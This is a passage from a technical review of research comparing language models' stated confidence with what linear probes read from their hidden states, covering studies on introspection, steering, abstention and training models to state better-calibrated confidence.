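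## How a stated confidence relates to what the hidden states hold

On IFEval++, Dong and colleagues' probe ranked prompts much better than the models' stated confidence did. This gap could mean that the hidden states contain a good forecast that the models fail to report, but it could also reflect the probe's training on labelled outcomes, which the models were not given when asked for their confidence.

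The probe's training labels make a large difference. Suppose a hidden-state feature tends to be high on prompts that demand all capitals, an instruction the model often fails to follow. Logistic regression will give that feature a negative weight, whatever its role inside the model. The model can't use the feature to forecast its own success unless its training has linked the feature with failure, and few training texts describe how often this model breaks a rule about capitals.

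Labels help even more with calibration, because fitting a probe to outcomes pulls its probabilities towards the observed success rate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on a model that predicts future events, compared with 0.093 for the probability the model stated after reasoning. Rescaling the stated probabilities might have closed much of that gap.

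### A trained probe against an untrained report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, made a similar comparison on a task without confidence ratings. A model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its hidden states for one of them. The model then has to identify that sentence without being given any examples. A linear probe trained on 288 labelled trials has to identify it from the hidden state at the last input token. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training.

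| Stage of training | Trained probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | – |
| Early (8.4 billion tokens) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The added vector leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens, and a probe can detect this trace even if the model makes no use of it. The probe did much better than guessing, which gives 11.1%, even on a network with random weights that had learned nothing. So although the probe was almost always right early in training, while the model was still guessing, this doesn't establish that the model had the information and failed to report it.

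The gap also depended on the set-up. The finished model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they added it six layers later. They focused on the first layer because the finished model's answers were most accurate there. A poor self-report under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do better, and the IFEval++ comparison tried only one way of asking.

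### How a rating forms after an answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The study measured confidence after the model had answered, using a prompt that contained a trivia question, the model's own short answer and a request to rate its confidence in that answer. The model could compute its confidence when it reaches the request, or compute it while processing the answer and retrieve it later.

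The researchers intervened at two positions, the line break right after the answer and the final colon, from which the model generates its rating.

- **Steering.** They added a vector that separates high from low confidence. At the line break this changed the rating most at layers 21 to 25, and at the final colon at layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from another question. A state from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. A state from another high-confidence question had no such effect.
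- **Blocking.** They stopped some tokens from drawing on others. When the final colon could not draw on the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When it could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed.

These results suggest that the model forms a confidence signal at the line break, from the answer's tokens, and retrieves it at the final colon. This can't be the only route, because blocking it left most ratings unchanged. The signal also contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%.

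Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the last token before the answer, where a probe that forecasts success would read the hidden state, but none of these interventions changed the later rating. A rating given after an answer therefore seems to depend little on what such a probe detects. They could also decode the answer's correctness from positions where steering had no effect, so a probe can find information that the model doesn't seem to use for its rating.

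The answers in this experiment were only a few tokens long. To rate compliance accurately after a 400-word blog post, the model would have to gather information from the whole text at the line break. A forecast must form in some other way, because there is no answer yet to evaluate.

### Whether internal confidence affects choices

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is related to anything else it does by letting models decline to answer. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence both from the probabilities of the four options and from a rating that the model gave in a separate exchange after it had answered.

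GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added a fifth option to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty or wording. In all four models analysed, the confidence ratings helped predict declining even after accounting for the option probabilities, although the ratings were worse than those probabilities at predicting whether an answer was correct. So the ratings reflect something related to the models' choices.

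The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B by pushing its hidden states towards low or high confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering. They found the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model preferred its best option to declining by a wide margin with questions on which the margin was narrow, so a direction that encoded only willingness to answer, not confidence, could have had the same effect.

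They also trained probes on Gemma's hidden state just before the answer. These explained 39% of the variation in the later ratings and 58% of the variation in confidence from option probabilities. But they predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for option probabilities. On these questions, the hidden state contained a good deal of information about how confident the model would appear but little about whether it would be right, so ratings that reflected that state more faithfully would not have predicted correctness much better.

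### Confidence and accuracy before an answer

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) adds support for the idea that models have a good forecast but fail to state it. Like Dong and colleagues, Miao and Ungar measured confidence before the model answered. One prompt told the model to rate from 0 to 100 its chance of solving a problem and not to solve it. A separate prompt asked for the solution. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model solved each problem over 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. On new problems, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model succeeded and up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

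The two probes had almost perpendicular weights. The cosine of the angle between weight vectors w₁ and w₂ is

cos θ = w₁·w₂ / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. For two random directions among 3,600 dimensions, about the size of this model's hidden states, the typical value is 1/√3600, or 0.017. Miao and Ungar conclude that the information needed for an accurate statement is present but that the model fails to use it.

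Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give similar scores. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those numbers are perpendicular but give every problem the same score. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets, but angles don't measure how closely the scores agree from problem to problem.

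A second method, which takes the difference between average hidden states, gave more mixed results. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were slightly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took these hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so merely asking for a solution seems to have caused the drop. This is a reason to ask for a forecast in a separate exchange.

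They also steered the model's stated confidence on each problem towards the probe's estimate of the chance of success. On competition mathematics, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The method requires access to hidden states, so anyone able to use it could read the probe's estimate directly.

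### Different ways of asking

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* tested how far stated confidence depends on how the model is asked for it, using five Qwen2.5 models with up to seven billion parameters. In two formats, the model rated an answer, either with a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that it was correct or with one of five labels, such as "fairly confident". In the third, the model decided whether to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

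Answers in the three formats were only weakly correlated. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and passing decisions, and 0.25 between labels and passing decisions. The paper attributes this to slight differences between templates, but the formats also used different response scales, and 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other answers.

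The clustering of stated confidences near the top of the scale doesn't explain everything. If p is the chance of being correct, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so passing is better only when p is below two thirds. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, so on those questions the stated confidence and the decision to pass can't both have reflected the same probability.

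The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues gives cleaner evidence about wording. They told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases with the same meaning and answer format. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the questions. A result from one template, such as the 0-to-9 scale on IFEval++, may therefore reflect the template as much as the model.

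The stated confidence in the Qwen2.5 study was also almost uncorrelated (0.09) with the predictions of a probe on the hidden state before the answer. But that probe had learned to predict whether repeated answers would agree, rather than whether they would be correct. On factual questions, when the probe first became informative, it usually predicted no better than the number of words in the question.

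### Forecasts trained on later hidden states

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) measured the confidence models stated before and after answering. For two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence stated before the answer had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. For five open-weight models, the averages on the same tasks were 0.61, 0.59 and 0.56. Ratings given after the answer were usually somewhat better, most clearly in mathematics. In the open-weight models, probes on the hidden states before the answer had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the confidence stated at that point.

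Hidden states after the answer are more informative than those before it, so Kale used them to train a better forecaster. A first probe learns to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. A second predictor then learns to reproduce that probe's score from the hidden state before the answer, so once trained, it needs only the question. These are the average AUROCs for the open-weight models.

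| Questions | Before the answer, ordinary probe | Before the answer, trained on later scores | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The method closes between half and three quarters of the gap. It probably helps because the later probe can give a lucky correct answer a low score, where an ordinary label would mark it only as a success. Kale reports better calibration than ordinary training with as few as 25 examples, but the later probe that scored them was trained on the full training set. The predictor also didn't transfer well between kinds of question, such as from facts to mathematics. It is a separate program, so it doesn't change the model's own statements.

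### Training a model to state a better number

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe's scores to change the confidence a model states. Their models reason, answer and then state a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe reads the hidden state after the reasoning but before the answer, so it doesn't make a forecast before generation. They had the model answer trivia questions many times, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and trained a base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses. In one response, the model wrongly names York as the UK's first European City of Culture, and they lowered its stated confidence from 85 to 66.

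Much of the benefit could come from training on outcomes, with or without a probe. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the model without a probe, penalizing it by the Brier score of the confidence it states. If the true chance of being correct is two thirds, the average penalty is 0.22 for stating 67% and 0.28 for stating 90%. The model therefore minimizes its average penalty by stating the true probability.

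Xi and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-14B. They trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on three others, with these average results.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.715 | 0.542 |
| Original model, rescaled | 0.714 | 0.274 |
| Trained on responses with their original numbers | 0.723 | 0.522 |
| Trained on the share of correct answers to each question | 0.747 | 0.227 |
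| Trained on the probe's scores | 0.783 | 0.113 |
| Trained with the method from *ConfTuner* | 0.815 | 0.125 |

Training on the probe's scores gave the lowest calibration error of these, but training directly on outcomes gave the best ranking. The original model therefore reported its confidence poorly at least partly because it lacked suitable training, and fixing this doesn't require a probe. The *ConfTuner* result comes from a single run on one model.

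The probe has weaknesses that a model trained on it can inherit. Its AUROC among several answers to the same question was only 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, so it mostly separated questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't. It also missed firm misconceptions. When Qwen chose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave that option a 67% chance of being correct, and the trained models were no better at detecting such errors. The probe's probabilities weren't useful on mathematics problems, although its ranking still was.

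### Reasoning before stating a number

An easier remedy is to let the model reason first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answer 270 questions and state its confidence after each answer. Without reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it reached 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

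With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy on the factual questions hardly changed (51% to 53%), but the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84, so the reasoning mainly helped the model judge its answers. A second model that saw only the reasoning could give similar confidence ratings, probably because the text includes the alternatives the first model considered.

Podolak and Verma's experiment shows that a model may report its uncertainty much better after writing out some alternatives. Their conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence to report, and has to explore possible answers to get one, goes too far. An AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is above chance, and probes have found information about success in other models before those models write anything.

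This seems to conflict with Miao and Ungar's finding that combining a rating with a solution does harm, but their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model could not use its reasoning. Reasoning can also make the rating less of a forecast. If a model drafts the sleep post while deciding whether it can reach 400 words, it has already done most of the work that a forecast before generation would avoid.

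### Uncertainty expressed in words

Some evidence suggests that a model's wording conveys its uncertainty better than the confidence number it states. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The models stated a numerical confidence with each answer, and a separate language model scored how uncertain the wording was, based on words such as "probably" and "might". Averaged over all models, these scores beat both token probabilities and stated numbers by roughly 10% on AUROC and on calibration error.

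So the rest of a response can be informative even when the number is poor. But Tao and colleagues didn't test probes on hidden states, so the result doesn't show that words convey everything a probe can detect. Part of the advantage also arose because small models often ignored the instructions for how to answer. The judge scored those responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC even when the responses contained no expression of doubt.

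### What has been tested on instruction following

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. For instruction following, researchers have compared probes with stated confidence, both before and after the response, but nobody seems to have traced how a model predicts whether it will comply or trained it to state better predictions.

A trained probe doesn't always beat the model's own report. In Agarwal's recipe experiment, asking the model worked slightly better, probably because it could list the ingredients it would use. The model has no similarly easy way to predict its use of commas or its word count.

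A fairer version of the IFEval++ comparison would train both methods on the same labels. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-8B to state its chance of success, using the 400 outcomes that trained the probe, and then test both methods on unseen cases. If they did equally well, the original gap would mostly be due to the probe's training. As with probes, the test would need a separate AUROC for each instruction type.
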